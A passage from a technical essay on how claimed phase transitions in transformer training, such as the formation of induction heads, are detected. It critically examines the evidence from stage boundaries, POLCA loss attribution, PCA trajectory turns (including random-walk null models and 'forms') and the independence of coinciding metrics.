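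The single transition that Olsson and colleagues described spans the third and fourth stages. Two first-layer heads start to attend more to the previous token after step 6,500. The prefix-matching scores of two second-layer heads start to rise only after step 8,500, and the in-context learning score improves during the fourth stage. This order fits how the two kinds of head work together. But the previous-token scores keep rising throughout the fourth stage, so the two changes overlap, and the boundary at step 8,500 separates only their starts. With more checkpoints, Hoogland and colleagues also found a smooth turn in the path of the model's outputs where Olsson and colleagues had seen a sharp corner.

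### Connections that form before the attention patterns

The induction circuit has an even earlier beginning in the weights. Each head writes its output along certain directions in the model's activations, and each later head reads from certain directions when it decides where to attend. A composition score measures how much these overlap:

‖*M W*‖ / (‖*M*‖ ‖*W*‖)

Here *W* is the matrix that determines what the earlier head writes, *M* is the matrix that determines where the later head attends, and the double bars denote the overall size of a matrix. A high score means the earlier head's output has a large effect on the later head's attention. Because the score depends only on the weights, it can detect a connection before either head has developed its characteristic attention pattern.

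In Hoogland and colleagues' model, the two future induction heads began to compose with first-layer heads near step 900, about 7,600 steps before their prefix-matching scores started to rise. Hoogland and colleagues say the foundations of the circuit were in place before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention.

This can only refer to changes related to induction, since much else was changing at the time. During the second stage, the loss fell by 1.22 nats, the model learned common short sequences, and some first-layer heads began to attend more to the previous token. The early connections may have first helped with short sequences and only later become part of the induction circuit. If so, induction did not begin when composition did, near step 900. Observation alone cannot show whether this happened.

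Hoogland and colleagues also trained a smaller transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, on linear-regression problems. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, its loss fell by only 0.12, compared with 2.21 in the stage before, but the model changed substantially inside. The coefficient fell by about 56, and many weights in the final normalization layer (which rescales activations before the output) went to zero. The model also became worse at problems with unusually large inputs while improving on typical ones. A smooth loss curve is therefore poor evidence that a network has not reorganized internally.

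In one version of the paper's title, degeneracy "drives" stagewise development, and a later version replaced "drives" with "and". The weaker wording fits the evidence better, because Hoogland and colleagues observed that the coefficient changed in the same periods as the model's structure and behaviour but left the question of cause to future work.

Their evidence also relies on changes that coincide, and the way they chose their metrics weakens it. They drew the stage boundaries first and then looked for metrics that changed between them. With enough metrics to choose from, such a search will often find one that changes in any given stage. This objection applies less to the heads in the third and fourth stages, because Olsson and colleagues had already identified those heads as parts of the circuit.

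### Jumps hidden within a smooth loss

More checkpoints do not help if the metric averages out the changes of interest, as the average loss does. Plotting the loss on each example separately recovers some of the hidden jumps, but a single example may depend on several abilities. To predict a digit in the answer to an addition problem, for example, a model has to identify the column and determine whether to carry a one. The loss on that digit may fall once for each ability, and sorting examples by their whole loss curves can miss one of these abilities.

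Kangaslahti and colleagues address this with POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), a method that divides each example's change in loss among directions in weight space. A direction is a particular combination of weights changing together. The method has five steps.

1. At each checkpoint, find the directions along which the average loss curves most sharply, leaving out any that earlier checkpoints have already supplied. Then discard directions whose movement raised the average loss over training as a whole, since these mostly reflect the weights moving back and forth.
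2. For each example and direction, multiply the slope of the example's loss along that direction by the distance the weights moved along it before the next checkpoint. Add a correction for curvature.
3. Add up the results over time, which gives a separate curve for each example in each direction.
4. For each direction, group the examples whose curves have similar shapes.
5. Date each example's jump with the formula that Chen and colleagues used. If the average date for a group falls after the overall loss has flattened out, call it a hidden breakthrough.

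Without the curvature correction, the calculation in the second step is

change in loss ≈ Σ (slope along *b*) × (movement along *b*)

where the sum runs over all the chosen directions *b*. Suppose the weights move 0.1 along a direction where an example's loss has a slope of −3, and 0.2 along another where the slope is +1. The contributions are −0.3 and +0.2, so the loss falls by only 0.1. Changes in different directions can therefore partly cancel, and an example's loss may look steady while two large changes are under way. Most of the hiding that Kangaslahti and colleagues describe comes from adding up falls that happen at different times, and not from cancellation.

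They tested the method on a model that adds three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits by position, and grouping them by their POLCA curves also picked out the examples that require carrying. They also report groups with a recognizable meaning in English text.

POLCA can therefore distinguish two skills that the model learns at the same moment if they involve different directions in weight space. However, Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that a single conceptual change may not keep to one direction throughout training, in which case the method could count it as several.

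Their definition of a hidden breakthrough also depends on when an example's curve accelerates most, not how abruptly. A group that improves gradually late in training could meet the definition, so the shape of the curves is still needed to tell whether the improvement was abrupt. And since the method selects examples because their curves match, a group's losses falling together is not additional evidence of a common cause.

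### Whether syntactic heads and induction heads form together

BERT's syntactic heads and the induction heads of other language models both appear fairly early in training. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) treat them as parts of a single "specialized heads" transition. They proposed that this transition causes a change in how well a model's predictions match human reading times. People tend to read a word more slowly when a language model assigns it a lower probability. As the model trains, this match improves up to a point, then stops improving or gets worse.

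Aoyama and Wilcox used the Pythia models and several GPT-2 models that they trained themselves with different batch sizes. These models process text from left to right and can develop both syntactic heads and induction heads. Aoyama and Wilcox dated each kind of head separately, by the first checkpoint at which its score passed a fixed threshold. The best match with human reading occurred close to both dates on three of the four reading datasets, even though the dates varied across three orders of magnitude. They also report that grammatical ability improved after syntactic heads arose, and in-context learning improved after induction heads arose.

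If both dates lie close to the same peak, they are also fairly close to each other, but the checkpoints are too far apart to show that the heads formed together. In the GPT-2 runs, the token count doubled from one checkpoint to the next up to 256 million tokens. One kind of head could pass its threshold at 33 million tokens and the other at 63 million, and both would first appear at the 64-million checkpoint. In Hoogland and colleagues' model, the starts of the third and fourth stages differ by a factor of only 1.3, so with this spacing both could easily fall between two consecutive checkpoints. The dates also depend on the threshold for each score, and there is no natural way to make the two thresholds equivalent.

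Two of Aoyama and Wilcox's results suggest that induction heads and syntactic heads should be considered separately. In the first, which comes from very small models, the match with human reading began to decline in one- and two-layer models but did not decline at the same point in a model with no attention layers. A one-layer model cannot form induction heads, so the decline can begin without them. Syntactic heads might be necessary, since one layer is enough for a head that attends to a related word.

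The second comes from removing heads one at a time. In Pythia-70M at 2 billion tokens, removing heads with high prefix-matching scores tended to improve the match with one set of reading times (correlation about 0.7). For syntactic heads, the correlation was weakly negative. In the small GPT-2 models, the signs were mostly reversed. Aoyama and Wilcox describe the results as mixed and conclude that particular heads cannot explain the decline.

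The opposite signs show that the two kinds of head have different effects, but not that they have different origins, since one change in a network could produce several components that do different jobs. Heads that specialize in one pattern also tend not to specialize in the other, so the two correlations would probably often have opposite signs anyway.

In a final experiment, Aoyama and Wilcox suppressed specialized heads during training, and the decline became smaller. This supports their view that the heads affect how the model learns afterwards. That view does not require the two kinds of heads to form in a single event, and their data show only that both form in the same broad period.

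### One cause with delays, or several changes

A single gradual change could make one metric reliably jump before another if the metrics respond to it at different points. For example, a circuit might grow steadily from zero to full strength over 10,000 steps. If an attention statistic starts to rise when the circuit reaches 30% of full strength, and accuracy starts to rise at 50%, the two jumps will be 2,000 steps apart.

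The first change might instead make the second possible, as a previous-token head normally does for an induction head. Or the two might be unrelated, with the first being easier to learn. In each case the order could be the same in every seed, so repeating the run does not show which explanation is correct.

Delaying or blocking one of the changes can rule out unrelated causes and distinguish between the other two explanations. If the first change enables the second, delaying the first should also delay the second, but blocking the second should leave the first intact. If both jumps reflect the same circuit at different strengths, slowing the circuit's growth should delay both jumps and widen the gap between them, and removing the cause of the later jump should always affect the earlier one.

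Chen and colleagues carried out the first half of this test on BERT. When they used a penalty to delay the syntactic heads, grammatical ability also came later. This is evidence that the two changes are related, provided that the penalty did not delay both directly. But they did not block grammatical ability while leaving the heads alone, so their results fit either two changes, with the first causing the second, or a single change that affects attention first and accuracy later.

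Induction heads provide better evidence of separate parts. When Olsson and colleagues built the previous-token step into the architecture, even a one-layer model went through the transition. The second part of the circuit can therefore form without the first head, as long as something else performs that head's function. This favours a sequence of changes over one circuit observed at two strengths.

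It is still unclear where the chain begins. One could test this in Hoogland and colleagues' model by preventing first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, starting at step 6,500, and checking whether the connections that began near step 900 keep strengthening. If they do, the connections probably have some use other than induction. If they weaken, the circuit was already forming thousands of steps before the jump in prefix matching.

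## Principal-component analysis of loss and output trajectories

Olsson and colleagues used principal-component analysis (PCA) to reduce the path of the per-token losses from 10,000 dimensions to two, and saw a sharp turn in it. But PCA can produce a turn from pure noise, and it can spread a single jump over two dimensions. To judge the turn as evidence, we need to know what the plot would look like if the network had not reorganized.

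### The procedure

The analysis starts by stacking the per-token loss vectors into a table, with one row for each checkpoint and one column for each token.

1. Centre the columns. Subtract each column's average from its entries, so that only the changes during training remain.
2. Find the first principal component, the direction in the 10,000-dimensional space along which the rows vary most. It is a list of 10,000 weights, one per token, whose squares add up to 1. The second component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. If *X* is the centred table, the components are the eigenvectors of *X*ᵀ*X*, in order of their eigenvalues.
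3. Compute each checkpoint's score on each component by multiplying the entries in its row by the component's weights and adding up the products.
4. Plot the second score against the first, with one point per checkpoint, and join the points in order of training.

A component's share of the variance is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. If the first two components have large shares, a two-dimensional plot captures most of the movement. The same procedure works on output trajectories, where the columns hold the numbers from which the model computes its predictions rather than holding the losses.

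### What a turn means

The model's movement between two checkpoints is a list of 10,000 changes in loss. The path is straight as long as the losses keep changing in the same proportions. It turns when those proportions change, for example because the tokens that had been improving level off and others start to improve.

The plot has no time axis, so a turn in the path is not the same as a jump. If every loss suddenly fell ten times faster in the same proportions as before, the path would stay straight and the points would be further apart. A slow change of direction can look like a tight corner if the model moved little while it happened. A wide bend in three dimensions can also look like a sharp corner when viewed from the side.

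Some turn in the plot is also nearly unavoidable. PCA makes the scores on different components uncorrelated across checkpoints, but two scores that each move in only one direction throughout training are correlated, either positively or negatively. So if the first score moves in one direction throughout, which is common when most losses are falling, the second has to reverse at least once. Only the position and sharpness of the turn can be evidence about the network.

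### The random-walk null model

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out where the turn falls when there is nothing to find. In a random walk, each position is the previous one plus a random step with an average of zero:

*x*ₜ = *x*ₜ₋₁ + *ξ*ₜ

They assume that the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps. In outline, the derivation goes as follows.

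1. In a space with very many dimensions, independent random steps are almost exactly at right angles to each other and have almost the same length. Take that length as 1.
2. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their entries. For the positions at steps *s* and *t*, only the steps they share contribute, so the inner product is the smaller of *s* and *t*. The randomness has now dropped out.
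3. The table of inner products between checkpoints, *XX*ᵀ, has the same non-zero eigenvalues as *X*ᵀ*X*, and its eigenvectors are proportional to the scores. PCA therefore needs nothing except this table.
4. After centring, the inverse of the table (for lists that average to zero) replaces each value *u*ₜ with 2*u*ₜ − *u*ₜ₋₁ − *u*ₜ₊₁, with a small correction at the ends.
5. A cosine passes through this operation unchanged except for a constant factor. With *a* = π*k*/*n*, where *n* is the number of checkpoints,

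2 cos(*at*) − cos(*a*(*t* − 1)) − cos(*a*(*t* + 1)) = 2(1 − cos *a*) cos(*at*)

6. The scores on component *k* are therefore proportional to cos(π*kt*/*n*). Its eigenvalue is 1/[2(1 − cos *a*)], which is close to *n*²/(π²*k*²) when *n* is large. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... = π²/6, its share of the variance is 6/(π²*k*²).

The first three components account for 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance, and the first twelve account for about 95%. The first score follows half a cosine wave over the run, and the second follows a full wave with half the amplitude. Because cos 2θ = 2 cos²θ − 1, the second score is a quadratic function of the first, so plotting the second against the first gives a parabola.

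| Position in the list of checkpoints | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| One quarter | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Midpoint | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| Three quarters | −0.71 | 0.00 |
| End | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The parabola turns at the midpoint, even though no particular event occurred there. Other pairs of components give more elaborate Lissajous curves, the paths traced by two waves of different frequencies. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these predictions closely.

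The result does not depend on the distribution of the steps, provided they have a finite covariance and spread over many more directions than there are steps. The losses on 10,000 tokens may not meet this condition, because many of them depend on the same few things that a model learns. But the effect appears well before the limit. The blog post *The purposeful drunkard* plots simulated walks on their first two components. A walk in 5 dimensions still looks random, but a walk of 250 points in 25 dimensions already looks suspiciously orderly. In 500 dimensions, the path moves steadily from one side to the other while dipping and rising once. According to a reader's comment on the post, the first component's share of the variance tends to be at least 61% whatever the number of dimensions.

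Training is not a plain random walk, so Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also considered several variations. If the walk drifts steadily in one direction, the first component picks out the drift and its share of the variance grows. Momentum, a training technique in which each step continues part of the previous one, moves variance towards the first components in a walk of finite length. A pull towards a minimum makes little difference at first. With a pull of 1% of the distance per step, the walk behaves like a plain random walk for about 50 steps, then wanders at a fixed distance from the minimum, which spreads the variance more evenly across the components.

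They then compared these walks with the weights of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with about 25 million parameters. The shares resembled those of a random walk with a large drift. In the middle of training, the plots were almost identical to those of a plain random walk, apart from extra movement along the first component. The network reached 71% accuracy on images it had not trained on, so a plot can look like a random walk even when training succeeds.

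The effect also occurs in data other than random walks. In 2023 the neuroscientist Maxwell Shinn described "phantom oscillations", wave-like components that PCA produces from data containing no oscillation. Dyer and Kording (2023) explain in a commentary on that work, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, that the data only have to vary smoothly in time or space. Training metrics usually vary smoothly from one checkpoint to the next, so waves in the scores need no special cause.

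### The shares in a trained language model

Hoogland and colleagues applied PCA to the outputs of their linear-regression transformer and of the small language model in which they found five stages. For the language model, the principal components explain shares of the variance very close to those for a random walk.

| Component | Random walk | Language model | Regression model |
|---|---|---|---|
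| First | 61% | 56% | 65% |
| Second | 15% | 15% | 8% |
| Third | 7% | 7% | 5% |

The first three components hold 78% of the variance in the language model. This does not show that the model's development was simple enough to describe with a few quantities, because the first three components of a structureless random walk hold 83%.

This does not mean that the model's outputs wandered at random. The loss fell by about 4.5 nats over the run, which a random walk through the space of outputs would not achieve. Three percentages also describe a path only very roughly, and many different processes would give similar ones. Drift, momentum or shrinking steps would each change the percentages, so the close agreement may be partly luck. The percentages also don't capture timing, so two runs could have identical percentages even if one changed direction at the midpoint of the checkpoints and the other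 at a real event.

The scores plotted against training steps are more informative. Hoogland and colleagues compared theirs with the scores of a simulated random walk of 5,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. The simulated scores were waves throughout, but many of the real ones resembled waves only during certain stages, so the random-walk model does not describe the whole run.

### One jump at slightly different times

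A real jump can also produce a turn that isn't evidence of anything more than the jump. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2016) describes this artifact in brain recordings from monkeys that compared two vibrations and reported which was faster. Among the components related to this decision, the second resembled the rate of change of the first, and the third resembled the rate of change of the second. Kobak and colleagues think these extra components are probably artifacts, because they had pooled neurons from different sessions and the timing of the responses varied slightly between sessions.

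The same reasoning applies to tokens. Suppose that every token's loss follows one curve *z*(*t*), scaled by an amount *aⱼ* and shifted by a small time *τⱼ*. Then

*aⱼ z*(*t* + *τⱼ*) ≈ *aⱼ z*(*t*) + *aⱼ τⱼ z*′(*t*)

where *z*′ is the slope of the curve. The losses now contain two patterns, the shared curve and its slope, and PCA gives each of them roughly one component. If *z* is an S-curve that falls from one level to another, its slope is close to zero except during the fall. The second score therefore rises and returns at the jump, and the plot turns there.

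For example, token A's loss falls from 4 to 2 early in a run of nine checkpoints, and token B's loss does the same one checkpoint later.

| Checkpoint | Loss on A | Loss on B | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1.87 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1.87 | −0.26 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 1.21 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | −0.21 | 0.56 |
| 5–9 | 2 | 2 | −0.95 | −0.11 |

The first component weights the two tokens almost equally (0.67 and 0.74) and explains 95% of the variance. The second weights them with opposite signs, so it measures how far A is ahead of B. Its score peaks at checkpoint 4, and the path turns there instead of at checkpoint 5, the midpoint of the run. If both losses had fallen at the same checkpoints, the second score would be zero throughout and the path would be a straight line.

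The turn in this example is at the right place, because the losses did jump. But the drop in the loss and the turn in the path reflect the same falls, so reporting them as two coinciding changes would count those falls twice. The second dimension does not indicate a second process either, since it reflects only that some tokens were slightly ahead of others.

This explanation remains possible when the losses on some tokens rise, because *aⱼ* can be negative. In Olsson and colleagues' study, the loss on "Potter" rose while losses on repeated phrases fell, and a single curve with different signs and small delays could describe both. The artifact cannot explain sustained movement in a new direction afterwards. In the example, the path stops once both losses have fallen, and it would continue steadily along a different line only if the losses changed further.

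### Forms

Hoogland and colleagues anticipated the random-walk objection. They write that Lissajous curves should be "understood as the null hypothesis" for plots of this kind, and that a turning point alone does not establish an important event. They also warn against dismissing every plot that contains such a curve, because a wave-like stage can dominate a plot and hide other stages that are not wave-like. They therefore look for moments, which they call forms, when the plots for every pair of the first three components have a special shape at the same time.

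The definition of a form uses the circle that best fits a curve at a given point. As the point moves along the curve, the centre of this circle usually moves. At a vertex, such as the tip of a parabola, the centre stops for a moment because the curve follows the same circle for unusually long. A form requires each of the three plots to have either a vertex or a sharp point (a cusp) at the same training step. At a cusp, the centre is the cusp itself. A single point *Q* = (*q*₁, *q*₂, *q*₃) must also give the centre in every plot.

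They found two forms in the language model, at about 7,000 and 17,700 steps. These are close to two of the four boundaries between stages, at 6,500 and 17,000 steps, but no form appeared near the boundaries at 900 and 8,500. In the regression model, the forms matched the stage boundaries less closely.

| Regression model | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage boundary (steps) | 1,000 | 40,000 | 126,000 | 320,000 |
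| Form (steps) | 2,500 | 34,500 | 106,100 | 168,900 |

The last form falls well inside a stage, and Hoogland and colleagues suggest that it may divide that stage in two.

They had smoothed the paths before looking for forms, so they checked that the smoothing had not created them. One check follows from the definition. If γₖ is the score on component *k* and γₖ′ is its rate of change, then at a form

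(γₖ − *q*ₖ) γₖ′ = 0

for each of the three components. Each score must therefore either equal the corresponding coordinate of *Q* or have stopped changing. In the language model, the first score was 109 at the first form, where *q*₁ was 99. At the second form the first score was −31 against −21, and the second was 33 against 33. The other scores were near a peak or a trough. The first score varies by several hundred over the run, so differences of 10 are small.

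However, a random walk passes this check exactly. At the midpoint of the walk, the first and third scores are zero and the second is at its lowest point. The plots of the first and second components and of the second and third both have a vertex there, and both circles are centred on zero. With *Q* at zero, the equation holds for all three components. The walk fails to be a form only because it runs straight through the centre of the plot of the first and third components instead of making a cusp. An approximate match in the other two plots is therefore no evidence against the null hypothesis, and such evidence has to come from the plot of the first and third components.

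The definition also leads to a second equation, in which γₖ″ is the rate at which γₖ′ changes:

(γₖ′)² + (γₖ − *q*ₖ) γₖ″ = 0

If a score equals *q*ₖ, the second term vanishes, so γₖ′ must also be zero. Together, the two equations mean that all three scores stop changing at an exact form. Hoogland and colleagues say they did not see the whole trajectory stop in this way, so the forms they found can only be approximate. How close an approximation has to be is a matter of judgement. Running the same search on simulated walks would show how often chance produces a match as good as theirs.

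Another check was to measure the distance between the model's outputs and *Q* without smoothing. Near each form, the distance stayed almost constant for a while. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because every point on almost any smooth curve in three dimensions has some centre from which the distance stays constant to the same degree of approximation.

The content of the forms is better evidence. Since *Q* is a combination of components, it corresponds to a complete set of outputs, which Hoogland and colleagues could inspect. For the form at 17,700 steps, just after the stage in which induction heads develop, the highest outputs were concentrated in passages where an induction head could predict the next token. The second component alone did not have the same content, so the geometry provided information that this component did not.

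The form at 7,000 steps tended to have high outputs where the next token started a new word and low outputs where it continued the current one. Hoogland and colleagues say that the turn Olsson and colleagues had observed is part of this form. In their model, the turn therefore came about 1,500 steps before the prefix-matching scores began to rise, and it concerned word boundaries rather than copying. With checkpoints spaced further apart, the turn could have appeared to coincide with the formation of induction heads.

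The analysis of forms belongs to the first version of the paper. The boundaries between the five stages do not depend on it.

### Several runs in one analysis

One model's trajectory offers little to compare a turn with, so *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) analysed 24 models together. Each model saw examples of a linear relationship between inputs and an output, and had to predict the output for the next input. The models differed in how many distinct relationships their training data contained, from one to 32,768, with one further model that saw a new relationship each time.

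Two strategies work well for this problem. Ridge regression, a form of least squares, estimates the relationship from the given examples and works for any relationship. The other strategy is to memorize the relationships in the training data and weight them by how well they fit the given examples. This is more accurate than ridge regression on familiar relationships but less accurate on new ones.

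In joint-trajectory PCA, all the models share one set of axes.

1. Choose a fixed set of inputs. Carroll and colleagues used 512 sequences with 16 predictions in each, which gives 8,192 outputs.
2. For each model, make a table with one row per checkpoint and one column per output.
3. Stack the tables on top of each other and apply PCA to the result. Each model then traces its own path in the same space.
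4. Compute the outputs of the two ideal strategies and project them into this space as fixed points, without letting them influence the components.

The second component corresponded roughly to the difference between the two strategies. Models trained on few relationships went directly towards memorization, and those trained on very many went to ridge regression and stayed there. Models in between first moved towards ridge regression but ended at memorization.

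Carroll and colleagues say that such turning points may mean nothing without independent support. Their support came from the loss on new relationships, which should be lowest when a model is closest to ridge regression. For models trained on 16, 64 and 128 relationships, this loss reached its minimum at about 2,600, 9,200 and 14,700 steps, and the second score turned at matching times. All the models had the same initial weights and checkpoint schedule, so an artifact of the schedule alone would have put the turn at the same step in each.

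The first two components held 27.5% of the variance. The relevant comparison is with 24 unrelated random walks of equal size, not with a single walk, for which the expected share is 76%. If the models had made unrelated walks, each would have moved in its own set of directions, and the first two joint components would have held less than 10%. The higher share indicates that the models shared a good deal of their movement.

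The first component is less informative about mechanisms. It closely followed each model's loss on the inputs used for the analysis, and Carroll and colleagues interpret it as a measure of how far development has progressed. The results also depended on checkpoint spacing. Logarithmic spacing gave much the same results as the mix of logarithmic and even spacing they used, but even spacing alone gave quite different ones.

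PCA can also be applied to a network's internal parts. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured susceptibilities, which describe how a component such as an attention head responds to a small change in the data. To estimate the susceptibility for a head and a token, they made many small random changes to the head's weights. The head probably helps to predict the token if the changes that raise the model's overall loss also tend to make the token less likely, and probably suppresses it if those changes tend to make the token more likely.

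For each layer of a trained model with 3 million parameters, researchers made a table with one row per token and one column per head. PCA of this table separated induction heads from heads that deal with common short sequences. The first component explained 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. The random-walk model does not apply to these shares, because the rows are tokens in no particular order, not successive moments in training. Stacking such tables from successive checkpoints would let researchers follow each head through training, but it would also bring time back into the analysis, and any turns in the heads' paths would need the same scrutiny as turns in the losses.

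### Checks on a turn

The simplest check is to plot each score against the training step. For a random walk, the first three components trace half a wave, one wave and one and a half waves over the whole run. If a jump caused the turn, at least one score should change quickly over a few checkpoints and much more slowly before and after.

Removing checkpoints gives a stronger test. In a run with 100 evenly spaced checkpoints, for example, the path might turn at the 50th. Repeating the analysis without the last 40 would move a random walk's turn to about the 30th checkpoint, the midpoint of those that remain, but a turn caused by an event at the 50th should stay there. Adding checkpoints around the turn also helps, because a corner may become a smooth bend at higher resolution, as it did for Hoogland and colleagues.

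A turn caused by small delays between tokens would still pass this test, since it is tied to a real jump. To detect it, one can find the step at which each token's loss falls fastest, shift the curves so that these steps line up, and run PCA again. In the example with tokens A and B, this removes the second component. That would mean one curve is enough to describe the losses, but it would not prove that the drops had one cause, because the later tokens might have improved only because of the earlier change.

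Researchers can also compare the position of the turn with turns in simulated walks. The prediction that it falls at the midpoint assumes that the model moves about equally far between checkpoints. This is rarely true, because networks usually change fastest early in training and researchers often save more checkpoints then. A fairer simulation takes the measured steps between checkpoints, reverses each with probability one half, and adds them up. This keeps the length of every step and the directions in which the losses tend to vary, but removes any consistent progress. Repeating the simulation several hundred times gives a range of positions and sharpness for turns that arise by chance.

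A comment on *The purposeful drunkard* suggests a permutation test, in which one scrambles the data and repeats PCA. The result depends heavily on what is scrambled. Shuffling the losses separately for each token destroys the continuity between checkpoints, so almost any slowly changing path, including a random walk, would look significant.

Ruling out a random walk does not show that a model reorganized, because steady improvement without reorganization would also differ from a random walk. In a second simulation, one can fit a smooth, gradual curve to each token's loss, add realistic noise and run the same analysis. If the simulated paths turn as sharply as the real one, and at the same step, gradual improvement is enough to explain the turn.

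## How much independent evidence the metrics supply

In the argument from coincidence, each additional metric counts as more evidence that the network reorganized. How much each one adds depends on whether the metrics are independent, a word with two easily confused meanings.

### Independent computation and independent errors

Two metrics are computed independently if they come from different data and different formulas. Their errors are independent if, once we know whether the network reorganized, a misleading result in one does not change the probability that the other is misleading. Metrics that are computed independently can still have dependent errors.

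Philosophers of science discuss the same distinction under the heading of robustness, the agreement of several methods on one result. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, call the first kind ontic independence and the second conditional probabilistic independence. They show that two pieces of evidence with only the first kind can support a claim less strongly together than separately, whereas the second kind guarantees that they support it more strongly together. Let *H* be the claim that the network reorganized, and let *E*₁ and *E*₂ be jumps in two metrics. The likelihood ratio of a jump is its probability if *H* is true divided by its probability if *H* is false. The ratios for two jumps multiply if both of these equations hold:

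P(*E*₁ and *E*₂ | *H*) = P(*E*₁ | *H*) × P(*E*₂ | *H*)

P(*E*₁ and *E*₂ | not *H*) = P(*E*₁ | not *H*) × P(*E*₂ | not *H*)

The second equation causes most of the problems. Suppose each metric jumps 80% of the time when the network reorganizes and 10% of the time when it does not. Each jump then has a likelihood ratio of 8, and two jumps with independent errors have a ratio of 64. But suppose most false jumps have one source, such as a bug in the evaluation code that moves every metric. When there is no reorganization, the bug occurs 8% of the time, and when the bug is absent, each metric independently has a 2% chance of jumping. A single metric still jumps falsely about 10% of the time, but two metrics jump falsely together about 8% of the time, instead of the 1% expected from independent errors.

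| Metrics that jumped | Likelihood ratio, independent errors | Likelihood ratio, shared source |
|---|---|---|
| One | 8 | 8.1 |
| Two | 64 | 8.0 |
| Three | 512 | 6.4 |

With a shared source, the extra jumps slightly weaken the case for reorganization. In this example, a real reorganization leaves each metric unmoved 20% of the time, while the bug always moves all of them, so perfect agreement slightly favors the bug. Stegenga and Menon give a more extreme example, in which a detective knows that half the suspects come from La Jolla. Blond hair and type A blood are each found in 60% of the La Jolla suspects and 40% of the others, but only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both, compared with 40% of the others. Learning that the culprit has either trait therefore makes La Jolla more likely, but learning that the culprit has both makes it less likely.

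The shared source can be hard to see. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists observed a new structure in bacteria, the mesosome, with both light and electron microscopes. Most scientists now regard it as an artifact. The microscopes worked on different principles, but Stegenga and Menon explain that the observations relied on the same sample preparation technique.

Wimsatt, in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), explains why the mistake is so serious. If *m* methods fail independently, each with probability *p*₀, all of them fail with probability *p*₀ᵐ. Five methods that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only once in 100,000 times. If they share a flaw, the figure could be close to one in ten. Wimsatt calls the resulting false confidence "illusory robustness". His main example is a set of twelve mathematical models of group selection, or natural selection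 acting on whole groups of organisms. Nearly all the models predicted that group selection would rarely matter, but experiments with flour beetles found a strong effect. The biologist Wade then found five unrealistic assumptions that each worked against group selection. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. The modellers included both supporters and sceptics of group selection, so their differences of opinion had not led them to use different assumptions.

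Researchers compute all the training metrics from the same checkpoints, so anything that disturbs the weights can disturb every metric.

### Reichenbach's common-cause principle

The step from a coincidence to a cause has its own literature. Hans Reichenbach proposed in 1956 that if two events occur together more often than chance would produce, and neither causes the other, they have an earlier common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) states the conditions that a common cause *C* of events *A* and *B* has to meet:

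P(*A* and *B* | *C*) = P(*A* | *C*) × P(*B* | *C*)

P(*A* and *B* | not *C*) = P(*A* | not *C*) × P(*B* | not *C*)

P(*A* | *C*) > P(*A* | not *C*), and P(*B* | *C*) > P(*B* | not *C*)

The two equations have the same form as Stegenga and Menon's. In Reichenbach's terms, *C* "screens off" *A* from *B*, which means that once we know whether *C* happened, learning whether *A* happened doesn't change the probability of *B*.

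Reichenbach's example is a theatre company whose two leading actors sometimes fall ill on the same night because they eat at the same restaurants. Suppose the food is tainted on 10% of nights, and each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill if it is tainted and a 10% chance if it is not. Both are then ill on 7.3% of nights, compared with 2.9% if their illnesses were unrelated. On a night when both are ill, the probability that the food was tainted is 0.064/0.073, or about 88%. The principle therefore explains a repeated correlation but does not establish what happened on any particular night, and a single training run is like a single night.

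The principle also applies only to distinct events. If one region of a dartboard lies inside another, a dart that hits the inner region always hits the outer one, and the correlation needs no earlier cause to explain it. The encyclopedia entry gives a similar example of a 2 kg brick that breaks in two at random. If one piece weighs 1.2 kg, the other must weigh 0.8 kg, because the weights add up to 2 kg. Metrics that depend on each other arithmetically are related in the same way.

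When a common cause has more than two values, its exact value may screen off its effects from each other even if a division into "high" and "low" does not. Suppose that a circuit's strength grows from 0 to 1 and that two metrics both depend on it. Among the checkpoints where the strength is above 0.5, the two metrics will still rise together. Sorting checkpoints into "before" and "after" a reorganization would therefore leave a correlation, even though a single cause accounts for all of it. The common cause principle also allows that cause to be gradual or to lie outside the network.

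### The four induction-head signals

The induction-head study reported a bump in the average loss, a rise in the in-context learning score, a turn in the principal-component plot and a rise in prefix matching. The first three signals have the same mathematical form. Olsson and colleagues ran every checkpoint on the same 10,000 passages of 512 tokens, which gives 5.12 million losses per checkpoint. Let ℓ(*i*, *j*) be the loss on token *j* of passage *i*. Then, at each checkpoint:

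average loss = (1/5,120,000) Σᵢ Σⱼ ℓ(*i*, *j*)

in-context learning score = (1/10,000) Σᵢ [ℓ(*i*, 50) − ℓ(*i*, 500)]

score on component *k* = Σᵢ *v*ₖ(*i*) [ℓ(*i*, *r*ᵢ) − *m*ᵢ]

In the last line, *r*ᵢ is a position chosen at random in passage *i* and kept the same for every model, *v*ₖ(*i*) is the component's weight for the token at that position, and *m*ᵢ is that token's average loss over the checkpoints. Apart from a constant, each metric is a linear function of the losses, meaning that it multiplies them by fixed weights and adds up the results.

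The metrics mostly use different tokens, however. The in-context learning score uses 0.4% of the losses and the component scores use 0.2%. A random position is 50 or 500 only once in 256 passages, so these two metrics have only about 39 tokens in common. If the losses on different tokens moved independently, such a small overlap would hardly matter. For two linear metrics with weights *w* and *u*,

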